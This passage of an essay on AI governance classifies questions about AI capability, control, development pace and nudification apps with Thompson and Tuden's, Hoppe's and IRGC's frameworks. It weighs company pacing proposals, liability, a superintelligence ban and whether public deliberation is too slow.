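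Thompson and Tuden would leave a problem with agreed ends to the judgment of experienced people. This advice is weaker for AI than for lead pipes, because Condorcet's argument for polling experts requires each expert to be right more often than wrong, and nobody has a record of predicting whether AI will escape control. Hoppe would add a search for knowledge to a negotiation. Governments and companies might bargain over who pays for safety research and who sees the results.

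For uncertain risks, IRGC advises avoiding irreversible steps and involving the people affected. This advice fits AI risk best because it doesn't require knowing the probability of harm. Under IRGC's broader 2017 definition of ambiguity, though, AI risk would count as ambiguous, and IRGC would recommend a public debate. A debate is a good way to find out how much danger people will accept, but it is poorly suited to estimating the danger itself.

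In practice the companies mostly rely on their own judgement. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. He wants a law requiring them. This is closer to IRGC's advice than a company checking itself would be, but the evaluators are still specialists, and most of the people who would suffer from a failure have no part in the process.

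### The dispute over pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could make systems improve faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that would give people the option of slowing AI development to gain more time, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

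They wanted a joint effort because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Two companies could agree completely about the facts and the aims and still race. Their problem would count as structured on Hoppe's grid, but they lack a way to hold each other to a promise, and expert calculation won't provide one.

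Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the plan includes a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day.

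David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan *regulatory capture*, meaning that companies get rules written to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The charge is partly a question of fact. An economist could estimate what audits would cost a new company, and legislators could exempt companies too small to train the most powerful models. But even if Anthropic would profit from the rules, they might still be necessary, just as people in tall buildings need a fire code that also benefits makers of fire doors.

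Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of a system of official approval. Under liability, officials don't have to predict every danger, and a company that knows more than its regulator still has a reason to be careful. Liability suits harms that a court can compensate, but it is much weaker against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it. Sacks also told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, which doesn't address their argument that a company slowing down alone would be overtaken.

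People in this dispute disagree about the danger, about whether China would get ahead, and about how much either matters, so the problem looks unstructured, at least among those with the power to decide it. The public seems less divided. Americans agree that AI is developing too fast if an official sets the threshold for agreement at 60 per cent, but not at 75 per cent. Trump has cited China as a reason not to slow down, while slightly fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll considered competing with China very important. The official could therefore classify the problem as "unstructured" or "ends agreed", depending on whose values he or she counts.

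For an unstructured problem, Thompson and Tuden expect an inspirational leader, Hoppe recommends learning through open debate, and IRGC would involve the whole of society. So far, the process has been closer to a contest between organised groups. Employees have signed statements, chief executives have published plans, and voters have taken part in an election. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) describes American legislation as largely stalled, though that may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

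The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws have suggested a procedure closer to accommodation. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), urged the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves. The companies could do this faster than Congress could pass a law. But they would be deciding how much danger everyone else must accept, and leaders in an accommodation are supposed to represent the groups they speak for. Anthropic's own survey suggests that few Americans would accept AI companies in that role.

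A much stricter proposal comes close to using the two axes as a test. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a statement with more than 50,000 signatories that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. In the grid's terms, development would have to wait until the problem was structured. The statement sets no threshold for either condition, and the ban could last for decades if experts kept disagreeing as widely as those in the surveys. Many signatories might accept that, but people with diseases that superintelligence might help cure would have reason to object.

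### A ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps, which make fake nude images, are the best candidate for a structured AI problem. People know what the apps do, hardly anyone defends them, and a ban is an obvious remedy. The European Commission announced that the EU's ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on 2 December 2026. For this problem, Thompson and Tuden would choose computation, Hoppe would choose ruling, and IRGC would treat the risk as simple and look for a routine measure.

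The EU's actual procedure only partly matches this. Legislators added the ban to the AI Act, and regulators now have to enforce it. That order makes sense, because deciding whether the ban covers general image editors means deciding how much to restrict a lawful product. The regulator has something like a structured problem only after legislators have made that choice.

It is far too early to know whether the ban will reduce the number of fake nudes. If the makers move abroad or people switch to image models on their own computers, legislators will still agree on the aim but will need to look for better means. IRGC would then have reason to reclassify the risk as uncertain.

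The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, until December 2027 or August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Hoppe would expect politicians to act first on the problem that looked structured. Another, more ordinary explanation is that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the postponed duties were late.

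| Question | Cell | Thompson and Tuden | Hoppe | IRGC | In use, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Structured, once testers agree on a test | Computation | Ruling by experts | Complex: add outside scientists | Company tests, with some outside evaluators |
| **Control** | Ends agreed, while safeguards are cheap | Judgment | Negotiation and a search for knowledge | Uncertain: avoid irreversible steps and involve those affected | Mostly the companies' own judgement |
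| **Pace** | Unstructured among decision-makers | Inspiration | Learning | Ambiguous: involve the wider public | Company decisions, lobbying and elections |
| **Fake nudes** | Structured, once legislators define the apps | Computation | Ruling by experts | Simple: use a routine measure | A ban by EU legislators, which regulators enforce |

### Is public deliberation too slow?

The main objection to the advice on pace is that AI may change faster than a country can discuss it. Ireland held its referendum on abortion more than a year and a half after its citizens' assembly first met. METR measures AI progress by the longest software task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, with length counted in hours of a human expert's work. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview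 of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The median expert in the survey had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

Delay is also more dangerous with AI than in the tap-water town, where the council could hand out filters while residents talked. There is no similar interim protection for AI development. Companies keep building during the debate, so a long debate amounts to leaving the decision to them.

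A defender of deliberation can reply that the public could discuss the rules in advance instead of discussing every model. The rules could cover how much danger is acceptable, which test results should stop a release, and who gets to check those results. Experts would then apply them within days. Hospitals do something similar when they decide before an epidemic how to ration intensive care, because doctors can't consult the public about each patient.

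A compulsory wait of sixty to ninety days would also help. It could give independent teams enough time to test a model against existing rules, though it is too short for a national debate. A wait is also fairly easy to reverse, so legislators could adopt one without first settling how fast AI should develop in the long run.

This reply works less well if the rules go out of date. A citizens' assembly that met in 2025 might have set limits for chatbots and said nothing about thousands of agents working together. The rules would need regular review, and somebody would need the power to act when a danger appeared that the rules didn't cover. If a government has that power, it might use it on weak evidence, as Bush and Blair did over Iraq. But a company can restart a training run that officials stopped by mistake, and legislators could make every emergency order expire after a few weeks unless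 they voted to renew it.
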